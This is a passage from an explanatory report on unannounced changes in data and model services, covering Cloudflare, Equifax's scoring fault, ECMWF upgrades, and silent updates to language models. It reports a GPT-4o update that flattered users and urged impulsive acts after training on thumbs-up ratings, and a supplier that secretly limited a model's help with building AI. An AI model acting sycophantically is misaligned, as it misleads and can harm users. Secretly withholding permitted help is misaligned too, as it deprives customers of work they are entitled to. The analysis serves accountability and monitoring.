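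Gradual release also takes time. If a new file had to spend ten minutes at each of four stages, it would reach the last customers after 40 minutes, and by then the query would have built eight newer ones. The company concluded in December that nearly instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary.

An accident during the repairs shows how much the pace of a change can matter. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new task meant to delete blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. The task requested the blocks awaiting deletion from a central service but left the relevant setting empty. The service treated the empty setting as absent and returned all the blocks, which the task began deleting. As in November, a query returned more than its author had assumed. But the task deleted the blocks gradually, and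 an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when about 1,100 of 4,306 had gone offline. A system for quickly rolling back to a saved copy would have sped up the recovery, but it was not yet in use, and engineers needed more than four hours after stopping the task to restore the last blocks.

### Rules for programmers and a shared change log

Cloudflare has also written its lessons into mandatory rules, and AI reviewers check every proposed code change against them. One rule forbids "unwrap" outside tests and build scripts. Another requires services to check that upstream dependencies are in an expected state before processing. The company says these rules would have stopped the November and December outages before the code was released.

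That is plausible for the crashes, but banning "unwrap" would not have repaired the file, and a proxy that handled the error badly could still have returned zeros. The rule about upstream dependencies goes further, but a programmer can check for an expected state only if somebody has said what it is. In November, nobody had written down the expectation that the query results would include only one database.

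The company now also requires a global change log. The permissions change came 23 minutes before the first errors, so a dated log open to every team would have let engineers see it as a possible cause. One reader on Hacker News asked why the engineers had not started by reversing every recent change, even those that seemed unrelated. A log would make this easier, but it becomes less useful as the number of changes grows, and Cloudflare releases software several times a day.

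Customers who write rules based on bot scores also depend on input that can change. Cloudflare used to release fixed versions of its model months or years apart, but it now retrains the model more often. Its documentation warns that scores can shift as a result and advises customers to review their rules periodically. A shop that blocks every request that scores below 30 may therefore be using a threshold it chose for an earlier model.

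## How data suppliers tell their users about changes: Equifax and ECMWF

In spring 2022, Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, sent US lenders wrong credit scores for about three weeks. Equifax had not meant to change any scores, so it had nothing to announce beforehand. It began investigating in March but told lenders only in May. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) spent nearly eight months preparing its users for an upgrade in May 2026, but some of them still ran into effects that no notice had mentioned.

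### A date that stood still

A credit bureau collects records of people's debts and payments and sells lenders a report on each applicant, often with a score. At Equifax, a system called the Online Model Server reduced each report to attributes, such as the age of the person's oldest account. A scoring model, such as one from the company FICO, then turned the attributes into a number.

On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the server's code. According to the *Consent Order* (2025) issued by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the server then calculated date-based attributes from a fixed date instead of the current one. The CFPB says Equifax had let "test code" into the live system. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022), which relies on a source at a credit report reseller, names two of the attributes at risk: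 the age of the oldest account and the number of inquiries within one month. An inquiry is a request to see someone's file, usually from a lender.

The orders do not give the fixed date, so suppose the server is stuck on 1 January and two people apply for a loan on 1 April. Ana applied for three credit cards in December and none since, so her true count of applications for the past month is 0. The server counts the month that ended on 1 January and finds 3, which makes her score too low. Ben applied for three cards in March, so his true count is 3, but the server finds 0 and his score comes out too high. Each person's oldest account also looks three months younger than it is. The same fault can therefore raise some scores and lower others. This matches what bank executives described in Fox Business' *Equifax sent lenders inaccurate credit scores on millions of consumers*, where they put some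 errors at 20 points or more in either direction.

### How far the scores moved

Equifax told resellers that about 88% of the mortgage scores from those weeks were unaffected. Fewer than 9% had moved by 10 points or less, fewer than 3% by 11 to 20 points, and fewer than 1% by more than 20. Still, according to the CFPB, more than 600,000 people had scores that were at least 10 points too low, and 139,000 of them lost 25 points or more.

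Equifax says that fewer than 300,000 people had scores that shifted by 25 points or more. If that figure covers both directions, up to about 160,000 people had scores at least 25 points too high. Some of them may have got cheaper loans than the lender intended, and would have had no reason to complain.

Equifax expected only a small number of people to have received a different credit decision, which is compatible with the CFPB's statement that thousands may have been offered worse terms. Gibbs Mura's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action*, from one of the law firms that sued the company, puts the number of people affected at about 4 million.

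### Why a lender could not see it

A score of 690 that should have been 702 looks ordinary to a loan officer. She has no correct score to compare it with and cannot calculate one, because FICO keeps its formulas secret. The underlying credit report was right, so checking it would not have revealed the error either.

Counting, which would have exposed the scanner upgrade in Grampian within days, would have worked badly here. Take Equifax's own figures and assume the worst, that every changed score fell, by the most its band allows, and by 40 points in the top band. The average would have dropped by

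0.09 × 10 + 0.03 × 20 + 0.01 × 40 = 1.9 points

For an average, the number of cases a test needs is

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × σ / δ]²

Here δ is the size of the drop and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely applicants' scores vary. Assuming σ is 70 points, the lender needs about 8,400 applications. Some scores actually rose, so the real drop was smaller, and halving the drop quadruples the number of applications needed. The lender's normal average would also have to stay steady to within a point or two, and a new advertising campaign could easily move it by more.

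A lender could have made a better check within a single credit file. Credit reports list inquiries with their dates, so a program could have counted the past month's inquiries and compared the total with Equifax's attribute. Like the Allegheny screeners who opened the original records, the lender would have used data that had not passed through the faulty step. But it would have needed the attributes as well as the score, and a reason to check Equifax's calculations.

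Equifax was much better placed than a lender to find the fault, because it could run two versions of its code on the same person. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) describes an analysis, done after the repair, in which Equifax compared the affected scores and attributes with simulated corrected ones. If it had compared the old and new code before the release, any difference would have been suspicious, assuming that the change was not supposed to alter scores. About 12% of files were affected, so a random sample of 25 would have had a 96% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.88²⁵). The share may have been lower on the first day, if the fixed date was then only slightly out of date. Even so, Equifax could have found the fault with a few dozen files, while a lender could hardly have found it with thousands.

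### Two months before lenders heard

| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 March | Equifax changes the code |
| 22 March | Equifax starts an investigation |
| 6 April | Equifax partly repairs the fault |
| 8 April | Equifax completes the repair |
| May | Equifax begins telling lenders and resellers |
| 2 August | Equifax publishes a statement |

The dates of the investigation and repairs come from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with the state. The settlement does not identify the person or check that prompted the investigation. Equifax's public statement (2022) dated the repair to 6 April, and Fortune (2022) noted that the company did not say how many people were affected.

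Equifax kept selling scores from the faulty server for 17 days after it started investigating. If it had told lenders on 22 March just that some scores were in doubt, they could have postponed borderline decisions or relied on the other two bureaus.

The news then spread slowly from company to company. On 19 May, SharperLending, a supplier to mortgage lenders, told its customers that about 12% of the files they had requested in those weeks were affected (*Equifax OMS Issue Remediated*, 2022). Eight days later, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, said they had only recently learned of the problem. Equifax was not notifying borrowers at that point. Many of the loans must have closed by then, so lenders had to review past decisions. Equifax offered to reimburse those that lowered a customer's interest rate, and dozens of lenders and insurers accepted, according to the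 Pennsylvania Attorney General.

### What the fault cost, and the new duties

Pennsylvania settled for $485,000, and Equifax estimated that 51,000 people there had received lower scores. New York, where an estimated 76,000 people had received lower scores, settled for $725,000 in January 2025 (National Mortgage News, *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*). The CFPB's $15 million penalty that month covered both the scoring fault and years of failures in handling complaints. The largest sum is the $100 million class settlement, which a federal court provisionally approved on 17 August 2026 (Orrick, *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement*, 2026). The final hearing is due in January 2027. Equifax denies any wrongdoing.

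The Pennsylvania settlement and the CFPB's order both require Equifax, including its Change Advisory Board, to review changes that it can reasonably expect to affect people's scores or files. Limiting review to these changes is a weakness, because dangerous changes are often ones that nobody expects to matter. For example, Cloudflare's engineers did not expect a change in database permissions to affect bot scores. Another clause of the CFPB's order avoids this problem by requiring Equifax to monitor the results of any change to its systems. New York added a duty to review customers' incident reports at least weekly, according to Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax*. One lender's complaint about odd scores may mean little, but several complaints in a week could reveal a fault.

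Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month from people who say their files are wrong. It usually forwards them to the bank or other company that supplied the record and accepts the answer. The CFPB found that Equifax also failed to connect single errors to their source here, because it had no process for considering, while it handled disputes, whether a particular supplier had a systemic problem. The order requires Equifax to track, for each supplier, how often people have to dispute the same item again and how often the supplier's answers are illogical.

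### An upgrade announced eight months ahead

ECMWF produces global weather forecasts and sends the data to national weather services, companies and the public. Its main model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), simulates the physics of the atmosphere. A newer model, AIFS, uses machine learning and starts each forecast from the IFS's estimate of the current weather. ECMWF upgraded both models on 12 May 2026.

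| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | ECMWF declares the new version of the IFS, Cycle 50r1, ready for implementation and holds the first webinar |
| Late January 2026 | It announces version 2 of AIFS |
| 26 February and 12 March | Webinars cover the forecast products, then the test data |
| March | The final test phase begins, first for the IFS and later for AIFS |
| 12 May | Both systems switch with the forecast that starts at 06:00 UTC |

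Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling (2025), in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, expected the upgrade in early 2026, but ECMWF later moved it to April and then to May. Users knew the final date in advance, and ECMWF's *Confirmation* named the first forecast run that would come from the new system.

Users could also run their own software on output from the new cycle for several months beforehand. In its March newsletter, ECMWF told everyone who receives data in real time that they must test before the switch, and listed changed variables, file names and formats as things to test. Registered users receive data according to stored lists of what each one wants. ECMWF could also edit copies of these lists in a test system to fit the new cycle, and the users could check the result.

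Testing can also expose the supplier's own mistakes. Before an upgrade in 2020, ECMWF found an error in how the new cycle calculated certain variables related to wind shear (the change of wind with height).

### The list of changed variables

When ECMWF changes what a variable measures, it often renames the variable too. In the 2024 upgrade it replaced CAPE, a measure of the energy available to thunderstorms, with MUCAPE, which uses the most unstable layer of air. Software that tries to read CAPE will find no data and probably stop, which is disruptive but easy to notice. If ECMWF had put the new quantity under the old name, the software would have kept running on different numbers, as happened when the payroll company put net pay in a column that used to hold gross pay.

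Data suppliers sometimes keep a name but change the data it refers to. ECMWF runs many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, along with an unaltered one called the control. In the 2026 upgrade, ECMWF stopped producing the old control and made a different data stream, previously called HRES, the new control. It had already aligned the two in the previous cycle, and it told users about the switch in advance.

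Notices also do not always match the data. In the ECMWF forum thread *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*, a user asked why snow depth was in the AIFS test files but not in the list of new variables. A staff member replied that ECMWF had dropped snow depth, which was already in the test files, because of unresolved problems. Without somewhere to ask, the user might have built software that relied on a variable about to be removed.

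The US National Weather Service uses a similar system of numbered Service Change Notices, which state when a change to its products will take effect.

### AI models that start from the new data

An AI weather model learns from past estimates of the atmosphere, so when ECMWF upgrades the system that makes those estimates, the model's inputs can change even if the weather doesn't. ECMWF addressed this for its own AI model, AIFS, by fine-tuning version 2 (continuing its training) on data that included output from the upgraded system, and by releasing the model and the upgrade together.

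Someone who runs a different model, or an older AIFS, does not get this treatment automatically. One forum user wanted to compare AIFS version 1.1 on starting data from the old and new cycles during a northern summer, but could only find new-cycle data from November 2025 onward. Nobody in the thread answered the request, so the thread contains no measurement of how much accuracy, if any, an older AI model loses.

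ECMWF does recalibrate one of its other products with every cycle. That product refines raw forecasts with decision trees, a simple kind of model, and updating them matters most when the forecasting model's rainfall physics changes. The 2026 upgrade fundamentally changed how the forecasting model simulates convection, the rising air that produces showers. A company that had fitted its own flood or crop model to the old rainfall forecasts would have had the same reason to refit it, just as Kheiron had to reset Mia's thresholds after the scanner upgrade.

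### What the notices left out

Within a day of the switch, users were reporting effects that ECMWF had not announced. The most dangerous was a shift in the AIFS map grid. Each row of the grid has 1,440 points, one every quarter of a degree of longitude, and the rows now started at 0° instead of 180°. A program that looked up the longitudes stored in the file would still have worked, but one that relied on each value's position in the row would have read every value from the opposite side of the world. Its forecast for London would have come from the same latitude on the 180° meridian, near Alaska's Aleutian Islands, and the temperature would have looked believable.

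A user who had compared the old and new file headers asked whether the shift was intentional. ECMWF replied that it was an unintended side effect and restored the old order from the 06:00 UTC forecast on 13 May.

Other faults were easy to notice. When averages over the set of AIFS forecasts were missing, one user's program returned an error. A member of staff checked the file for 240 hours ahead and found the data there, but the user had asked for 300 hours, and everything beyond 240 was missing. ECMWF then regenerated the missing data for all the earlier runs. In another product, files arrived with "test" in their names where users' software expected "prod". ECMWF also had to explain to a customer why some forecasts were arriving about 20 minutes later than before.

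The months of testing may have prevented many other problems, but there is no count of them. The forum contains only faults that somebody reported, and nobody recorded how users who tested fared compared with users who did not.

### What a useful change log entry contains

The two cases suggest seven things that each entry in a change log should contain. The last column is hypothetical.

| Part of the entry | ECMWF, May 2026 | What Equifax could have written in March 2022 |
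|---|---|---|
| What changed | New versions of both forecasting systems | New code on the Online Model Server |
| When | 12 May, 06:00 UTC forecast | 17 March, with the time |
| Which fields | Lists of new, changed and discontinued variables | All scores and attributes from that server |
| Expected effect | Better forecasts, and a warning that users' software might break | None: every score should stay the same |
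| Test data | Several months of output from the new cycle | The same reports scored by the old and new code |
| Contact | Support portal and public forum | A team that collects reports of odd scores |
| Way back | None, as the new cycle replaces the old one | The previous code, and a list of every score sold since the change |

The expected effect is the easiest part to leave out, especially when people expect none. But anyone with two sets of scores can test the claim that "every score should stay the same", and a single changed score refutes it. Without that statement, an engineer who sees that 12% of scores have moved has to wonder whether somebody intended it.

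A plan for reversing a change has to cover the data as well as the code. In the same month as the scoring fault, another coding error at Equifax duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. Equifax fixed the code on 12 April but needed until at least November to remove the copies. Suppliers of language models publish change logs too, and some let customers temporarily stay on a pinned version, which the supplier promises not to alter.

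### Data contracts

A change log describes changes after somebody has decided to make them. A data contract is a written agreement, made beforehand, about what a dataset contains and what the supplier may do to it. Teams often write it in a form that software can read. For the payroll file in the first example, the entry for income might be:

- **Name and unit:** monthly_income, in US dollars
- **Meaning:** gross pay for the calendar month, before tax
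- **Missing values:** empty, never 0
- **Permitted range:** 0 to 100,000
- **Changes:** 60 days' notice, and a new name if the meaning changes

Software can check parts of this on every delivery and reject a file with a missing column or a negative income. It could not tell gross pay from net pay, so the payroll company would have to keep its promise about what the column means. The last rule helps by making a change in meaning visible. If the company has to call the new column monthly_net_income, the lender's nightly job fails to find monthly_income and stops, and somebody looks into it that day.

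A contract can also state rules that connect several fields, and these catch more errors. For Equifax, one rule could be that the age of the oldest account equals the date of the request minus the date that account was opened. A program can test this on every file, and a frozen date would immediately make every file with an account fail. Cloudflare had a similar unwritten rule, that its feature query should return columns from only one database.

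The notice that data users can secure by contract depends on their bargaining power. A team can demand 60 days' notice from colleagues, but a small lender can hardly dictate terms to Equifax, and someone who downloads ECMWF's free data has no agreement to enforce beyond the published terms.

### Lineage records

A supplier can warn only the users it knows about. A lineage record is a map in which each dataset is a point and each program is an arrow from the data it reads to the data it writes. Two of the seven focus groups had similar automatic diagrams.

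Before a change, an engineer follows the map's arrows forward from a table to find every report and model that depends on it, and tells their owners. After a strange result, an investigator follows the arrows backward and looks for recent changes along the way. With such a map, Cloudflare's engineers could have seen before the permissions change that a bot-detection program read the catalogue of columns. The map would have shown them whom to ask, but not that the program would break.

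Lineage records usually stop at the edge of an organisation. Equifax knew the resellers it sold to, but in at least some cases it was the resellers who passed its news on to the lenders, and the lenders had sold loans to others. ECMWF could prepare registered users' settings for them because it stores lists of what they receive, which are a partial lineage record. It has no such list for people who download the free data, some of them from copies on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's servers, so they have to follow the forum or a mailing list to learn of changes.

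### Unread notices and unannounced faults

Sending users more notices does not necessarily prepare them better. ECMWF's *Upcoming IFS and AIFS changes with user impacts* lists two IFS upgrades and updates to both AIFS models for 2026, and the second IFS upgrade will require all users to switch to a newer file format. A lender with dozens of suppliers would receive far more notices, most of them about fields its models don't use. Its staff might start to ignore them, as hospital staff do when they get too many alerts. With lineage records, a supplier or a filter could send each team only the notices about fields it uses.

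Users may also be unable to tell an announced change from a fault. After the May upgrade, a user wrote on the forum that temperature and rainfall were missing from the first time step and asked, "What am I doing wrong?" It is unclear from the thread whether the data had moved, ECMWF had lost it or the user's program was at fault.

The larger limit of change notices is that suppliers cannot announce their mistakes in advance. The code change behind Equifax's wrong scores would probably have looked harmless in a log, and the shift in ECMWF's grid happened during a very well documented upgrade. In such cases a log helps only afterwards, by narrowing down the possible causes. A lender that noticed something odd on 25 March and found a log entry for a change to the scoring server on 17 March would have known to ask about it.

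No one has measured how much time these notices save or how much harm they prevent in either case. A fair test would compare similar changes with and without notices and count the pipelines that broke, including those that broke silently. Surveying users after an upgrade would be easier, but people who read notices and test their software are probably more careful in other ways too, so the notices would not explain all of their better results.

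## Language models that change behind the same name

ECMWF gave its users months of test data before it switched forecasting systems. Companies that build on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, may get no warning, because a supplier can change a model and keep its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls a change silent if it materially affects users and the supplier has not publicly disclosed it.

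### What a model's name covers

Suppose the lender in the payroll example stops buying income data and asks applicants for payslips instead. A program sends the text of each payslip to a language model, asks for the applicant's monthly income, and writes the answer into the table that the credit model reads. A supplier runs the language model on its own computers and charges for each request, so the lender does not control this upstream step.

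Each request names a model, such as "gpt-5", but the supplier can change several things behind that name that affect the answer. These include the weights, which are the numbers set in training, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the customer's text. They also include the filters that screen requests and answers, and the routing that decides which server or version handles each request. To save money, suppliers may store the weights with fewer digits, which is called quantization. None of these changes alters the lender's program. Payslips usually list both gross and net pay, so if a new version began to return the net figure, the lender would refuse the same applicants as it did after the payroll company's switch.

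Changes to the system prompt, as well as to the weights, can cause trouble. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt went live in Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Suppliers offer language models under two kinds of name. An alias, such as "gpt-5", is a label that the supplier can redirect to a newer version. A pinned version, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", refers to one dated copy. According to the companies' documentation, Google's auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable model, and Anthropic's aliases "update over time". Some customers set a model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary at random, to zero and expect the same answer every time. At best, this works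 only until the supplier redirects the name to a different version.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

In 2023 many ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the model's March and June versions on the same questions. In the first draft of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

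The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in that test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always that it was not, so neither was really checking. The June version would have looked far better on numbers that are not prime. The paper also counted computer code as a failure if it did not run exactly as the model returned it. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, so code that was otherwise correct could fail.

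The objection is sound, but it does little to help a business that relies on the model. A program that ran the model's code directly would have stopped working in June, even if the model had lost no ability. The distinction matters more when choosing a remedy, because a customer can often correct changed behaviour by rewording a prompt or stripping out the formatting, whereas lost ability calls for a different model.

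The study was also weak evidence of silent updates because, as Chauvin and colleagues note, the two versions were explicitly different. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues provided better evidence, finding significant shifts in a third of the commercial machine-learning services it tested.

### A flattering update that passed its tests

Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, all under the same name. One update, rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

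OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before the release. The model did well on most standard tests, though none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and several were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

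The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial with users relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please people would therefore tend to do well in the trial. The testers' unease was the only warning from a different source, much like the original records that Allegheny's screeners could open.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Someone comparing ChatGPT's answers over those six days could have seen the model change three times under the same name.

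OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it, and its release notes gave too little detail. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates, describe their known limitations, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

### Three faults on Anthropic's servers

Anthropic's model Claude gave worse answers in August and September 2025 although nobody had meant to change it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the software and servers that run the model.

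| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong routing | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Correction released from 4 September |
| Wrong settings | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Reversed on 2 September |
| Compiler error | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Reversed on 4 and 12 September |

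The third fault, a compiler error, had been present for some time. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround for a related problem, and it happened to hide the compiler error too. They later removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause of the related problem, and this exposed the error. Sculley and colleagues describe the same danger in data pipelines, where correcting an old mistake can break components that had adapted to it.

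Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month as the reports became more frequent. At first, only 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 were misrouted. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% were misrouted. A user's later messages also tended to go to the same server, so some people had a string of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of the programming tool Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted.

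A rough calculation shows that a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, would register little of this. Suppose the model gets 10% of the questions wrong on the right servers and 30% wrong on the others. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall error rate rises from 10% to 10.16%. By the formula used earlier for recall rates, a test would need about 218,000 questions to detect the rise reliably. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, the error rate would be 13.2%, and about 590 questions would be enough.

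The benchmark would also have to run on the systems where the fault occurred. Anthropic has promised to test its live systems continuously to catch errors like the one in routing. It says the delay also arose because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer may still pass a test. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with the change they had made that day.

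Anthropic told users on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September that it had found the causes, and published its full report on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault. Pinning a version would not have protected customers, because the faults were in the systems around the weights.

### Changes in 2026

Claude Code users complained again in early 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April, again found three causes, and this time all three came from deliberate changes to the product:

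- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it began to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. The program should have done this once, but because of a bug it did so at every later turn, and Claude forgot why it had made its choices. Anthropic repaired the bug on 10 April.
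- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Customers who used the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API), as a lender's program would, were unaffected. The company had tested the third change for several weeks without seeing a loss. The bug in the second change had passed human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. Staff also often used a different build of the program from the public one.

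Anthropic told users about the first change in a message inside the program and later added notices about how to switch back. Most people kept the new default anyway.

Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD, an outside user, analysed 6,852 stored session files containing 234,760 tool calls (the model's requests to read files, run commands and so on), according to InfoQ (2026). She found that Claude had moved from studying the code first to editing it first. InfoQ adds that Anthropic's report does not confirm all of her claims, but that the symptoms match closely. Other users offered weaker evidence, pointing to falling benchmark scores. The researcher Paul Calcraft replied that the scores came from different sets of questions and that the differences were small where the sets overlapped, as Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports.

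A supplier may also hide a change on purpose. For two days after launching its model Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic secretly limited the help it gave with building advanced language models. According to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the possible methods included altering prompts and steering the model's behaviour. Anthropic estimates that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. It ended the practice on 10 June, now shows a message when it blocks a request, and has called the secrecy a mistake. A customer's tests would have revealed the limits only if they had included requests for help with building such models.

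### What suppliers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall built a scorecard of 29 questions to measure how well outsiders can follow changes to language models. They applied it to nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. With four further questions, they also assessed seven companies, including Amazon and Together AI, that run other developers' models. The first nine companies averaged 16.4 of a possible 37 points, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23.

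| What the public can find | Suppliers, of 9 |
|---|---|
| Versions or dates in model names | 9 |
| Release notes | 8 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| Documentation of a version that customers can pin | 5 |
| Records of behaviour changes in existing models | 3 or 4 |
| A list of which version each alias points to | 2 |
| The exact version that the safety tests covered | 1, in part |
| A way to match the served model to its tests | 0 |

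The paper reports four suppliers that record behaviour changes in its text, but three in the score beside it. Either way, most of the release notes mainly cover new models and prices, so they are little help to a customer whose existing model has started to behave differently.

The name "deepseek-chat" is a clear example of a moving alias. The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered a model under that name since May 2024, and its release notes list ten releases for it over 19 months. Anyone who read the notes could follow the changes, but a program that used the name would have switched models automatically.

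The last row of the table matters most to someone who chose a model for its safety results. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives scores for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", while its API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not identify which dated version produced the scores. Anthropic comes closest to linking its scores to a specific version. It names a fixed version and reports that it ran its evaluations on the final release, though some of its figures are the highest across several internal versions. Its customers still have to trust that the servers run the named version.

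Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each version with a hash, a code computed from the contents that changes if the contents do, and keeps old versions available. A tester who records the hash can later confirm that the copy is identical. Together AI is the only one of the seven hosts that publishes how heavily it has rounded each model's weights.

The same model can differ from one host to another. Microsoft's Azure adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not have. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, while Amazon's service listed it until September. A company that moves between hosts should test the model again even if the name is the same.

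One person scored all the suppliers. The second author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score them independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. The scorecard also covers only public information, so a supplier with a low score may keep careful records that it does not publish.

### When a supplier would have to speak up

Rules on AI often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead. A capability trigger would require the supplier to evaluate a model again if its score on a set of benchmarks moved past a threshold, if it refused markedly more or fewer requests in a fixed safety test, or if it gained a dangerous new ability. A drift trigger would require new documentation if the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts shifted too far. A component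 trigger would require the supplier to disclose any change to the system prompt, filters, routing, tools or computing budget in a log within a fixed time. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations.

The component trigger would have recorded the word limit in Claude Code and the change in load balancing on 29 August 2025, so a customer whose answers got worse that day could have asked about that change. It would not have revealed the original routing fault of 5 August, since Anthropic did not know about it. The GPT-4o update might have set off the drift trigger, but only if the fixed prompts included some that invite flattery.

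Disclosing every change to a component would add to the notices that customers leave unread. Suppliers could also tune a model to do well on known test prompts while its other answers drift. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting approved outsiders run secret ones.

Outside testers also face a legal obstacle. Six of the nine suppliers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either directly or through broad clauses against competing products. Abraham and Bucknall want the law to protect good-faith testing for research, auditing or governance.

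### Pinning a version and watching it

A customer's first defence is to use a pinned version. The lender can then test the successor on old payslips before switching, as ECMWF's users could. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so pinning only postpones a change. It also relies on the supplier's promise not to alter the pinned version.

Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to check that promise. A language model picks each piece of text, or token, from a list of candidates with different probabilities, and some suppliers return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. The numbers vary a little between identical requests, so they compared averages:

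S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of candidate tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i before and after a given moment. Suppose three candidates average −0.2, −2.0 and −4.0 on Monday and −0.3, −1.6 and −4.1 on Tuesday. The differences are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, so S is 0.2. That would mean little on its own. The researchers reported a change in a live service only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

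In laboratory tests, the method detected changes as small as one step of further training. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, checking a model every hour costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives that need longer answers.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular supplier) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None was among the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored. Thirty-four involved open-weight models, which customers might have expected to be stable because anyone can download the weights. The researchers contacted some of the suppliers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation from the suppliers, nobody can be sure that all 37 changes were real.

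The method needs log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on the marketplace OpenRouter returned them. A supplier could also recognise the test and answer it from an unchanged copy. The method doesn't show whether a detected change made the answers better or worse. An hourly check would probably have missed the early stage of Anthropic's routing fault. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server at random, a check would have landed there about once every five days, and one odd reading barely moves an average.

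### Fixed tests and fresh cases

To learn whether a change matters, the lender has to test the model on its own task. It could keep a few hundred payslips whose correct income its staff have already confirmed and run them through the model every day. With the right answers known in advance, it would not need to wait a year for repayments. By the formula for recall rates, the lender would need 37 payslips to notice an update that raises the share the model misreads from 2% to 10%, and about 1,400 to notice a rise from 2% to 3%.

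Keeping the old answers makes the test more sensitive, because the lender can look for individual payslips whose answer has changed. In the switch from gross to net pay, the new answers would all be too low, and a clerk who read five of them side by side would see why.

A fixed set of prompts goes out of date. If a large employer introduces a new payslip layout, the model may misread it while still getting every stored payslip right. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, therefore recommend that hospitals pair fixed cases with clinicians' review of fresh ones. They want some of the cases drawn at random from those no system has flagged, and they want reviewers not to see the automatic verdict. The planted errors in mammograms showed why reviewers should not see it.

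The lender could, for example, have an employee read 50 randomly chosen payslips a week and write down the income on each before looking at the model's answer. She would find about one mistake a week at the usual error rate and about five after the update. She would have the original document in front of her, whereas the loan officer saw only a number on the screen.

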